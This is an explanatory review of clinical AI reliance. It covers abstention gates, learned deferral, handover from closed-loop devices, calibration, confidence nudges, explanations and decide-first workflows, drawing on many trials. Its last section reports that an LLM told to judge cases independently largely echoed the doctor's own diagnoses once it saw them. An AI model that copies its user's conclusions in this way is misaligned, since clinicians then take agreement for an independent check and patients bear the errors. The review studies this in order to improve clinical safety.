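The rest of the gate is software. The operators were clinic employees who had never photographed an eye and had four hours of training. They took two pictures of each eye, and within seconds a separate algorithm checked focus, colour balance, exposure and the area of retina in view. If the pictures failed, the operator learned whether the problem was the field of view or image quality, and tried again. After three failed attempts, the operator widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and could try up to three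 more times. If these attempts also failed, the system reported insufficient image quality and gave no diagnosis. About 65% of participants passed with their first set of pictures, and 24% needed the drops.

An independent reading centre graded 852 participants, and the system gave an answer for 819 of them, a coverage of 96.1%. Its sensitivity for more-than-mild retinopathy was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%. It missed 25 people with the disease and wrongly flagged 65 without it, so 11% of its answers were wrong (the selective risk). The recruiters had sought out some high-risk patients, so these counts would differ in an ordinary clinic.

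Of the 33 people whose photographs the system rejected, 10 (30%) had the disease, compared with 24% of those it gave a result for, so a rejected photograph is no reason for reassurance. Cataracts, which cloud the lens, made usable photographs harder to get. The system flagged 173 of the 208 people who had the disease. If the clinic also sends every rejected patient to an eye specialist, 183 of the 208 (88%) get a referral. If it does not follow up rejections, 83% do.

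The gate checks whether a photograph is good enough to read, and the 25 missed patients all had photographs that passed. A clear photograph can also show a disease that the system was not built to detect. Eleven participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the system reported that it had detected no retinopathy in six of them. A family doctor who takes that result to mean that the patient's eyes are healthy is misusing the device.

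*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a handheld successor that takes one picture per eye and keeps essentially the same quality check. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports that a rival autonomous system, AEYE-DS, has since gone through three pivotal studies in more than 1,200 patients. Several of the paper's authors work for the manufacturer of AEYE-DS.

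### Learning when the clinician does better

Chow's rule gives a referral a fixed cost, but clinicians outperform a tool on some cases and do worse on others. Learned deferral estimates where the difference lies from past records. The best-known medical example is CoDoC, which Google DeepMind and Google Research published in 2023. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, explain that it needs three facts about each past case:

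- the AI tool's confidence score, from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease)
- the clinician's reading of the image
- the true diagnosis, for instance from a biopsy

CoDoC needs no access to the images or to the AI tool's inner workings, and a few hundred cases are typically enough to train it. It learns from these cases whether the tool or the clinicians were more often right at each level of the tool's score. For example, if the tool had been right in 60% of past cases with scores near 0.5 and the clinicians in 80%, a new case with that score would go to a clinician. If the tool had been right in 99.5% of cases with scores near 0.02 and the clinicians in 99%, the system would accept the tool's answer. CoDoC generally deferred to clinicians on cases with intermediate scores and accepted the tool's answer on those with low or high scores.

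On a large set of British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual workflow without missing more cancers. In simulations where the AI could decide some cases alone, clinicians had to read only about a third as many. These results come entirely from historical records of clinicians doing their normal work, not from running the system in a clinic. A radiologist who receives only the cases that software couldn't settle might read more carefully, or might lose her sense of what an ordinary film looks like. Dvijotham and Cemgil accept that hospitals and manufacturers would have to study how clinicians behave with such a system before using it. Letting the AI decide cases alone also carries a risk, because no clinician sees the cases it confidently gets wrong, whether it scored them high or low.

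### Whether medical LLMs abstain

An AI tool that reads medical images has a short list of possible outputs, to which its developer can add "not analysed". An LLM, however, will write a fluent reply to nearly any question, even one that lacks the information needed to answer it. Ong and colleagues contrast LLMs with older aviation automation, whose designers built in explicit failure modes and standard alerts. They leave open whether engineers can hold generative AI to comparable limits.

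Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested a range of LLMs on multiple-choice questions from American medical licensing exams and from AMBOSS, a commercial question bank. They prepared four versions of each question: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one from which an LLM had removed details essential to the answer, and one with both changes. They counted abstentions and measured uncertainty by the number of answers in each list that conformal prediction produced, with α at 10%.

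Offering models the option to abstain generally increased both uncertainty and abstention. Removing essential details had much less effect. For safety, it should have had more, since missing details are a good reason to abstain and an extra option is not. Larger models did not consistently do better. Worked examples in the prompt and step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference to abstention, and Qwen models abstained slightly less often in "thinking" mode. Machcha and colleagues note that this agrees with a 2025 test by Kirichenko and colleagues, which covered subjects beyond medicine.

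Human annotators then reviewed a sample of the questions with missing details and judged that the model should abstain on 78% of them. It abstained on only 13% of those. When it did abstain, the annotators agreed 71% of the time. The 13% and 71% figures match 5 out of 38 and 5 out of 7 cases, so the sample was probably very small. If so, the true abstention rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 28%, and even 28% would be poor for a safety feature.

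Since the models were generally less accurate when their lists were longer, a developer could add a rule outside the model that withholds answers whose lists exceed a set length. This would help less when essential details are missing, because removing them barely lengthened the lists. An input check looks more promising for that problem. A dosing assistant, for example, could refuse to reply until the clinician has entered the patient's weight and kidney function. Such a check works only where the developer can specify beforehand which facts matter, which is feasible for drug doses but much harder for an open question about a puzzling patient.

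The results are a limited guide to current practice. A doctor typing into a chat window doesn't give the model a list of options that includes "abstain". The models tested included GPT-4.1, which several newer generations have since surpassed, and the researchers had to leave out OpenAI's reasoning models because the company does not release the probabilities the method requires. Newer models may abstain more reliably, but the weak effect of model size is a reason to test whether they do.

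### Confident errors, drift and full waiting rooms

A gate gives clinicians longer runs of correct answers, which lead them to rely on the tool more. In the example of 1,000 cases, the gate raises a clinician's chance of seeing no errors in her first twenty answers from 19% to about 44%. She may reasonably conclude that the tool flags uncertain cases, and so check its answers less.

The gate could help or harm patients. Without it, a doctor who accepts half of the tool's 80 wrong answers makes 40 errors. If the tool abstains, it gives only 32 wrong answers. A doctor who checks as carefully as before accepts 16 of these, and the gate helps as long as she makes fewer than 24 mistakes in the 200 withheld cases. If she stops checking the tool's answers, she accepts all 32, and the gate does harm once she makes more than 8 mistakes in the withheld cases, an error rate of 4% on what are probably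 the hardest cases. None of the automation-bias experiments described so far tested a tool that abstains, so any estimate of how much less doctors would check is a guess.

Drift, a gradual or sudden change in the data, can make a threshold wrong even if it was right when the developer set it. Drift is easy to notice if a new scanner makes the model less confident, because the tool abstains more often and users complain. It is more dangerous when confidence stays high while accuracy falls. The tool may still answer 80% of cases while its error rate on them rises from 4% to 8%. Sánchez notes that a model that always gives the same output for the same input can still drift silently as the patient population changes; with one widely discussed sepsis model, routine use did not reveal the problem. The developer can recalibrate on recent cases, but only once the true diagnoses are known, which may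 take years for a slow-growing cancer.

Referrals also need someone to receive them. If a department takes 200 films a day and its tool withholds 20% of them, the 40 withheld films take a radiologist 3 hours and 20 minutes at five minutes each. If a new scanner doubles the share withheld, they take 6 hours and 40 minutes, and the hospital has probably already counted on the time the tool was supposed to save. Staff may then skim the withheld films, or the hospital may ask the manufacturer to relax the threshold, which lets more doubtful answers through. In the terms of Chow's rule, the penalty for a referral rises with the length of the queue, so a threshold chosen without regard to staffing is likely to be wrong on a busy day.

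In the retinopathy trial, referring everyone whom the system flagged or could not assess would have sent 271 of the 852 participants to an eye specialist, including 88 without the disease. Some patients who are referred may also never be examined. Abràmoff and colleagues noted in 2018 that fewer than half of patients with diabetes kept to the recommended schedule of eye examinations.

### Taking over from a closed-loop device

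A radiologist can return a few hours later to a film on which an AI tool has withheld its answer, but an anaesthetist may have very little time to act when an automatic drug pump stops controlling the dose. The anaesthetist also may not have been following the case closely while the pump was working. The University of York says on its healthcare automation project page that clinicians may lose track of the patient's situation when an automated system is in control, so hospitals need careful protocols for monitoring and handover.

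FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices, which does not bind manufacturers, recommends entrance criteria so that a device starts automatic treatment only when it has enough information about the patient. It also recommends limits on what the device can deliver while running. For instance, a device that blends oxygen with anaesthetic gas should never supply less than 21% oxygen, the proportion in ordinary air.

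For faults, the guidance gives the example of a drug pump whose sensor becomes disconnected. The handover would go roughly as follows:

1. The device detects that the signal has gone and leaves closed-loop mode.
2. It falls back to a dose fixed in advance.
3. It alerts the clinician and shows why the mode changed, how much drug the patient has received, the recent vital signs and how to fix the fault.
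4. The clinician takes over the dosing or reconnects the sensor.
5. Before automatic control resumes, the device asks what treatment the clinician gave in the meantime, so that the total stays within its safety limits.

A fixed dose gives the user time to take over, but how much depends on the patient's condition. It may be adequate for a while if the patient is stable, but if the patient is bleeding, a dose that was right when the sensor came off may soon be dangerous. FDA therefore advises manufacturers to consider how long users take to react, whether they have access to the controls and what training they need, and to verify that users can take over. It also recommends that clinical studies record how users respond to real faults.

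A device that controls a patient's condition well can hide the need for a clinician to take over. Suppose a pump keeps a patient's blood pressure normal by raising the dose of a drug while he bleeds internally. The monitor's alarm stays silent. When the pump reaches its maximum dose, the pressure falls, and the clinician takes over a patient who has been getting worse for half an hour. To guard against this, the guidance recommends that manufacturers display current and past doses and warn the user when the device is close to its limits or has run at its maximum rate for longer than expected.

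Pilots have met the same difficulty. Ong and colleagues describe the 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 at San Francisco, in which the crew relied on the automatic throttle to hold the aircraft's speed, did not realise they had set it up wrongly, and became too slow to stay in the air. They also report that pilots who have lost manual skill through constant use of automation are often slower to notice anomalies and less ready to take control. When pilots no longer understand what the automation is doing, their rule is to reduce it step by step, or switch it off, until they do. An anaesthetist can follow the same rule if she notices the problem first. If the device detects the fault and disengages by itself, she loses the intermediate steps and has to work out the patient's condition while already responsible for the dose.

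## How the tool displays confidence and reasons

Even when a tool withholds its doubtful answers, some of the answers it gives are wrong. The display can help clinicians find these errors, and developers have it show confidence scores, coloured lights, written reasons and marks on images. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct output and rejecting incorrect output.

A display can get clinicians to reject more wrong answers simply by making them suspicious of every answer. Suppose a tool is wrong in 80 of 1,000 cases, and a doctor rejects half of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. A new warning raises those figures to 60% and 15%. She now catches 8 more errors, but she also rejects 92 more correct answers and has to diagnose those patients herself. If she gets more than 8 of them wrong, the warning has done more harm than good, but it would still look like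 a success in a trial that counted only the errors caught.

### Calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the tool is right, so that of the outputs given 80% confidence, 80% are right. A hospital can check this by sorting past outputs by their score and comparing each group with the true diagnoses. An invented tool might give these results:

| Confidence shown | Outputs | Right | Share right |
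|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 58 | 58% |
| 80% | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| 95% | 700 | 595 | 85% |

The tool's lower confidence scores are close to calibrated, but its high scores overstate its accuracy. A doctor who trusts the 95% confidence shown for those 700 outputs would expect 35 errors, but there are 105.

An uncalibrated score can mislead even a doctor who uses it sensibly. Suppose she is right 90% of the time on the cases in the bottom row. She would reasonably follow a tool that shows 95%, but if the tool is right only 85% of the time and she always follows it, her accuracy falls to 85%. A score that is too low leads her to overrule advice that was better than her own judgment.

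A tool can also become poorly calibrated when it moves to a new hospital. The collapsed-lung reader described earlier catches nine collapses in ten and wrongly flags 5% of the other films. If half of the films in the developer's test set show a collapse, about 95% of the flags are right, and the developer could accurately label each flag as 95% certain. In a hospital where 1% of films show a collapse, only about 15% of the flags are right, so the label is badly wrong even though the software performs as before. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, includes calibration among the results to ask about before trusting an AI tool. This example suggests asking for results from patients like one's own.

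Besides being well calibrated, a confidence score has to be lower on the cases the tool gets wrong if it is to help the doctor find them. A tool that is right in 92% of cases and shows "92%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but its score doesn't help the doctor find the other 8%.

### A traffic light for LLM advice

LLM advisers usually show no confidence score. In the June 2026 preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested whether adding one would help. An earlier trial by the same group had found that wrong LLM advice misled trained doctors.

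The trial randomised 72 doctors, all trained in using LLMs. Each worked through six vignettes (written patient cases) and could choose whether to consult the advice ChatGPT-5.1 had produced for each one. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the advice for three of the six.

One group of doctors saw the advice alone. The other also saw a nudge that stated ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets and gave a percentage rating with a traffic light for the particular case. Reviewers who did not know each doctor's group marked the answers against a rubric covering the possible diagnoses, the findings for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Doctors who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be large or barely noticeable.

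In a registry entry with the same title, Lahore University of Management Sciences describes how the light works. Three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the advice, and the software averages their ratings. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if the benchmark accuracy were 80%, ratings of 90%, 75% and 60% would average 75% and turn the light red.

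One of the three raters is therefore the model that wrote the advice. If GPT-5.1 rates its own advice at 95% and the other two give it 80% and 70%, the mean is about 82% and the light is orange. Without the self-rating, the mean would be 75% and the light would be red. The rule also compares stated confidence with measured accuracy, which makes sense only if the ratings are calibrated. If LLMs tend to rate almost everything above 90%, the light will almost never turn red.

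Using several raters helps most when they make different mistakes. If each of the three missed 20% of wrong answers independently, all three would miss the same error less than 1% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). But LLMs learn from much of the same text, so they could all miss an outdated drug dose that appears in many old articles. In the worst case, they would all miss the same 20%. The light beside a wrong answer would then be orange or even green, and the doctor would have more reason to accept that answer than if there were no light.

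The trial was probably an easy test in this respect, because the researchers had planted the errors that GPT-5.1 rated. In ordinary use it would be rating its own mistakes, which it seems more likely to miss.

The trial can't separate the effects of the nudge's accuracy statement and light, because every doctor in the treatment group received both. Separating them would take four groups, shown only the statement, only the light, both, or neither.

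Nor does the 7.6-point gain show whether the nudge made doctors reject good advice. If the score averages all six vignettes, the gain could mean 15.2 points on the three with errors and no change on the others. It could also mean a gain of 20 points on the flawed advice and a loss of 4.8 on the sound advice. The distinction matters because half the advice in the trial was wrong. With a tool that is wrong one time in ten, the second pattern would give

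0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 4.8 = −2.3 points,

and the nudge would make doctors slightly worse on average.

### General information about the tool

Other studies suggest that the light had more effect than the accuracy statement. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested such disclaimers in a randomised trial with medical students and concluded that they do not work. A disclaimer that appears on every answer gives a student no reason to doubt one answer more than another. An accuracy figure is more informative than a vague warning, but it is also the same for every case.

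Asking doctors to judge the tool for themselves has not worked well either. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, doctors read medical histories alongside an AI system's lists of possible diagnoses. Those who did a trust-calibration exercise were no more accurate than those who did not, and they overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%. The paper suggests that one reason may be that the exercise did not alert doctors when they were trusting the system too much.

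The amount of information about a tool may also matter little. In another preprint, *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 420 American family doctors and internists about a fictional tool called MedAssist. They used vignettes in a sequential multiple-assignment randomised trial (SMART) design, in which each doctor read a case in stages and a new randomisation decided what came next. The patient needed a decision about either an antidepressant or a referral for an ADHD assessment. The doctors received either more or less information about the tool, which then recommended for or against treatment.

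Doctors who received more information were no more confident in their decisions and rated the tool's contribution to care no higher. But doctors who had used AI or knew it well rated that contribution 0.35 points higher on a five-point scale than other doctors did. Doctors deciding about the antidepressant, which Kim and colleagues treated as the riskier choice, said they trusted the tool less and relied more on their own examination, although this finding came from an exploratory analysis.

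The study measured what doctors said about a tool, not whether they caught its errors. The 2021 chest X-ray experiment on the source of advice showed that doctors can rate advice as poor and still follow it just as often. The answers also came from about 4% of the 10,000 doctors sampled, in 2023 and early 2024. The study is therefore fair evidence that a longer description won't change doctors' attitudes much, but it provides no evidence about over-reliance.

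### Why a good reason can support a wrong answer

Explanations seem to offer what a general warning lacks, since they differ from case to case and give the clinician something to check. But an explanation helps her to tell right answers from wrong ones only if it is less convincing when the answer is wrong. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds that the answer is right, given a convincing explanation = (odds that it is right without one) × P(convincing | right) / P(convincing | wrong)

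If a tool is right 73% of the time, and 90% of its explanations are convincing whether or not the answer is right, then a convincing explanation leaves the chance that the answer is right at 73%. If 90% of the explanations for right answers were convincing but only 45% of those for wrong answers were, a convincing explanation would raise that chance to about 84%.

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, concluded that modern AI's explanations are close to equally persuasive whether its recommendations are right or wrong. In their experiment, 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions with AI that was right in 73% of cases. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The students treated the AI as 15.2 points more accurate than it was.

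On average the explanations still helped, by about 3.3 points (0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9). They made students accept more advice of both kinds, which helps when most of the advice is good. The size of the effect is uncertain, because another version of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox*, reports a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6, which reduces the average benefit to about 1.9 points.

A wrong explanation can be persuasive even when every fact it cites is true. For example, an LLM might attribute a man's chest pain to acid reflux because the pain began after a meal and he has had reflux before. The doctor checks both facts in the notes and finds them correct, but checking them doesn't reveal that the explanation left out the pain spreading to his left arm. Fluency adds to the problem. People learn to treat a clear, detailed reason as a sign of knowledge because colleagues who can give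 one usually know the subject, but an LLM can write just as clearly when it is wrong.

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested explanations of this kind on 111 medical students who had not yet started their main clinical rotations. The students answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American licensing exam, with correct explanations, misleading ones or none. According to a news report by Solan (2026), the misleading explanations often used accurate premises to support a false conclusion.

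Students with no explanation got 21% of the questions right, those with correct explanations 23%, and those with misleading explanations 9%. When students with misleading explanations answered wrongly, they chose the option the explanation promoted in 70% of cases, compared with 25% for students with no explanation. On the questions where the misleading explanations were most persuasive, 82% chose that option, compared with 18% without an explanation.

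Correct and misleading explanations raised students' confidence by the same amount, from 1.4 to 1.9 on a three-point scale. With correct explanations, students were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but with misleading ones their confidence was about the same either way. A student who relies on how sure she feels to decide whether to ask a supervisor would then be no more likely to ask when she was wrong.

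Students given wrong explanations chose the option those explanations promoted on about 64% of all questions (70% of the 91% they got wrong), while students given correct explanations chose the right option on only 23%. It is hard to see why students would follow wrong explanations so much more often than correct ones. Perhaps the correct explanations pointed less plainly to one option. The questions were also far too hard for these students, since 23% is barely above the 20% they would get by guessing if each question had five options.

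The trial is good evidence that a plausible but wrong reason can mislead a novice, but weaker evidence that correct explanations are useless. In the editorial *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) also pointed out that the students were taking an artificial test rather than working through cases under supervision.

### Explanations for experienced clinicians

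In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether practising clinicians, who know more than these students, could spot bad explanations from AI models that had been deliberately biased. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged cases of respiratory failure (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). A model rated whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease. Half of the clinicians saw only the ratings. The others also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the parts of an image that most influenced the model (Medical Xpress, 2023).

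The biased models made clinicians less accurate, and showing heatmaps did not correct this. A heatmap shows which parts of an image the model relied on, but not how it used them. If a model wrongly diagnoses heart failure and the heatmap highlights the heart, the heatmap looks sensible. If it highlights a patch of bone instead, the clinician has to notice this and understand that bone is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

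Heatmaps may add little even when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was too small to distinguish from chance.

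More recent evidence is more encouraging about experienced doctors, but not about explanations. In an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, Xu and colleagues had nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, diagnose skin conditions with AI. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that LLM explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. The doctors' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, and medical students deferred to wrong advice more than the doctors did. Xu interprets this to mean that experts test an explanation against what they already know, while novices may treat it as part of the evidence.

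The explanations still did not clearly improve the doctors' performance. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lists the displays they tried: a prediction with a confidence level, similar images, a heatmap, and an LLM's reasons in plain language. The doctors did best with the prediction alone, improving by 25.8% according to DHInsights, compared with 17.7% with the LLM's reasons, though the difference could be due to chance. With the LLM's reasons, however, doctors' confidence matched their accuracy more closely, the reverse of what happened to the misled students. A closer match could help a doctor decide when to order another test or ask a colleague.

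Combining two kinds of explanation may work better than either alone. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students read chest X-rays with AI advice and with text explanations, heatmaps, both or neither. Text alone led to over-reliance, but text with a heatmap was the most useful display, possibly because readers could compare the two. For example, a sentence about fluid at the base of the left lung looks doubtful if the heatmap highlights the right lung. The study also found that an explanation full of errors did harm when the AI's answer was right, so bad explanations can lead readers to reject correct answers as well as accept wrong ones.

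### Outlines on the image and the patient's record

An outline around a suspicious area is a simpler aid than a heatmap or a written reason. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) found that these outlines improved the accuracy of doctors who were not radiologists by 5.7%. Radiologists improved by 3.4%, which could be due to chance. But all the advice was correct, so the experiment shows only that outlines help doctors accept good advice, not whether an outline around a harmless shadow would have misled them.

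Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, also tested outlines with wrong advice. Their pilot varied whether radiologists believed that the AI result would stay in the patient's file. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan for possible lung cancer. The first time, they had no AI. The other three times, they saw results that supposedly came from AI but that the researchers had chosen. The researchers labelled four X-rays with cancer "normal" and eight without cancer "abnormal".

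| Condition | Cancers missed when AI result was wrongly "normal" | Needless scans when AI result was wrongly "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept, no outline | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted, no outline | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with outline | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The outline significantly reduced missed cancers, but its effect on needless scans could have been due to chance. It also helped radiologists recognise more of the cancers that the AI had correctly labelled, so it appears to have helped whether the AI was right or wrong. None of the displays came close to eliminating the harm from an incorrect "normal" label.

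The fall in missed cancers is surprising, because a film labelled "normal" had no outline on it. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that outlines on the other films saved effort, which left radiologists more attention for the unmarked ones. The order of the sessions could also explain the fall. The session with outlines always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same films for the fourth time, although the sessions were on average nearly four months apart. The analysis also included only five radiologists, so four mislabelled cancers gave just 20 readings, and the improvement amounts to two or three of them.

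Believing that the AI result would be deleted reduced needless scans significantly, but only from 86.0% to 80.5%, or about two readings in 40. The drop in missed cancers could have been due to chance. Bernstein and colleagues think that radiologists are less willing to contradict the AI when the file will record it. If the AI was right, a lawyer could use the disagreement against them. Nobody in the experiment faced a lawsuit, so the effect may be stronger in a real hospital.

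However, a hospital that deletes the AI's results cannot later work out how often they were wrong or how often radiologists followed them. It could store the results in a separate log, outside the patient's file, but radiologists who know about the log may be just as reluctant to disagree with the AI.

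## Making the clinician decide first

Confidence scores and explanations usually appear with the AI's answer, which may have already shaped the clinician's view by the time she reads them. Another defence is to have the clinician decide first. A radiologist, for example, reads the film and records her finding before the software shows its result, so the result cannot influence what she records. If the two differ, she can see the disagreement and has to resolve it. When the AI's result is on the screen from the start, nobody can tell from her agreement whether she read the film or went along with the software.

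Deciding first should help most with omission errors. In the eye-tracking study of British breast screening, when readers could see the AI's marks, they missed about twice as many of the cancers it had overlooked as when they worked without it. If they had first read each case without the AI and kept to their findings, it could not have caused the extra misses.

Deciding first ensures that the clinician forms an independent judgement, but the clinician can still abandon it. Participants in the Swedish eardrum experiment answered alone first, and wrong AI scores still led them to give up about half of their correct answers.

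### Where the software can step in

A forcing function is a design feature that blocks the next step until the user has done something required. Software can apply one at several points:

- It can hide its output until the clinician enters an answer, as in the radiologist's case.
- It can show a recommendation but leave the order form blank. If the AI suggests 500 mg of a drug, the doctor types the dose herself instead of approving a form that already contains it. She has to look at the number, although she may simply copy it, and she may mistype it.
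- It can ask for a reason before she accepts or rejects the output. If it asks only when she rejects, agreeing becomes the quicker choice, which encourages automation bias.
- It can refuse an order until she takes a further step, such as phoning the pharmacy. This is a hard stop.

Hiding the output conflicts with another common use of AI, sorting the queue. If the software has moved a film to the top of a radiologist's list, she already knows what the software concluded when she sees it there.

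### An experiment with meals

Doctors used cognitive forcing functions before they had AI. These are meant to interrupt quick, habitual judgement at the moment of decision, and include checklists, diagnostic time-outs and instructions to rule out an alternative. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice in an experiment outside medicine with 199 people recruited online.

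Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested answers and was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence figure. Others had to answer first, click to request the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. Another group had no AI.

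| Choice of ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing functions reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but people using them still did much worse on the cases the AI got wrong than people without AI. For the complete decision, including the replacement ingredient, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that could be due to chance. The three forcing functions did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first over a 30-second wait.

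Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that participants lost some of the benefit of good advice. If the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply the following accuracy on the rest:

suggestion shown at once: (56 − 0.25 × 8) / 0.75 = 72%

forcing function: (57 − 0.25 × 27) / 0.75 = 67%

Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, rating them 2.95 on a five-point scale and the simpler displays 2.64. Across the experiment, higher trust in the system and a stronger wish to use it were associated with worse performance when the AI was wrong. A hospital that chooses between two designs by staff preference may therefore choose the one that protects patients less.

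The benefit may also depend on the user. When the AI was wrong, forcing functions raised the share of complete decisions that were right from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Both groups gained about equally on the easier choice of which ingredient to remove.

### The AI as first or second opinion

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 doctors access to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, while they worked through written cases. Doctors with access had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while the model alone scored 92%. This disappointing result led to the most direct test of whether it matters if doctors consult an LLM before or after making their own diagnosis.

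Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused the cases and the scoring but gave the consultation a fixed structure. They randomly assigned 70 American doctors, almost all in internal medicine, to one of two workflows built on a customised GPT-4 system. Each doctor had an hour for up to six cases.

In the first-opinion workflow, the doctor pasted the case into the system, read the AI's five possible diagnoses and seven suggested next steps, and then wrote her own answer. In the second-opinion workflow, she first wrote her answer without the AI, using ordinary resources such as PubMed and Google, and then pasted the case and her answer into the system. The AI gave its own analysis, followed by a table of where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis. The doctor then had to keep or revise her answer.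 Doctors in the first-opinion group could ask for the same table.

Graders who did not know the source of each answer scored it out of 19, with points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Doctors averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% with the AI as second opinion and 85% with the AI as first opinion. The AI alone averaged 87% according to the paper's results section (90% according to the abstract). Its score was not significantly different from that of either group of doctors using it, but the comparison included only 30 AI answers.

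The 75% baseline is less independent than it looks, because it comes from the second-opinion group's first answers. Some of that group's improvement could have come from looking at the case again rather than from the AI.

Doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 3.0 points higher overall than the second-opinion group, who saw it after making their own assessment (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most affect a patient, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). In the second-opinion group, scores on these parts rose in 52 of 146 cases after the doctor saw the AI's answer and fell in 12.

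This result counts against deciding first, but only for a tool as good as this one was on these cases. An AI that scores higher than the doctors will usually help those who follow it. Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the AI's output, so the trial cannot show which order protects doctors better when the AI is wrong.

### Holding on to one's own first guess

An earlier study of X-rays did separate right AI advice from wrong. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's results with the image. The other eight saw them only after entering provisional answers, which they could then change.

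On the findings where radiologists most often agree, and where the reference answers are therefore most reliable, those who decided first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% compared with 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% compared with 96%). Deciding first therefore gained 4 points on wrong output and lost 2 on right output. At those rates it improves average accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time:

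2 / (2 + 4) = 33%

The AI was wrong on about 6% of findings. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, so the calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows why a defence against rare errors can make the average result slightly worse.

The radiologists who decided first rarely changed their answers. They revised 70 of 10,560, and only about 5% of those on which they and the AI had disagreed. They also rated the AI as less useful, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. They seem to have dismissed the AI's results once they had committed to an answer, even though the AI was more accurate than they were.

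Other doctors have been more willing to revise. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), junior specialists diagnosed cases alone and then saw an AI's suggestions. They corrected 35% to 47% of their wrong diagnoses but also abandoned some correct ones. These figures exclude disagreements in which the doctor's original diagnosis was right, so they are not directly comparable with the 5%. A junior doctor reconsidering one diagnosis probably also changes her mind more easily than an experienced radiologist with 33 findings on the screen.

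### When the AI copies the clinician

A doctor's answer can also influence an LLM's. Everett and colleagues had instructed their system to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer. They then checked 58 cases and found that the AI's list contained all three diagnoses a doctor had first proposed in 48% of the second-opinion cases, where the AI had received the doctor's answer, and in 3% of the first-opinion cases, where it had not. Much of the apparent agreement therefore came from the AI repeating the doctor's diagnoses.

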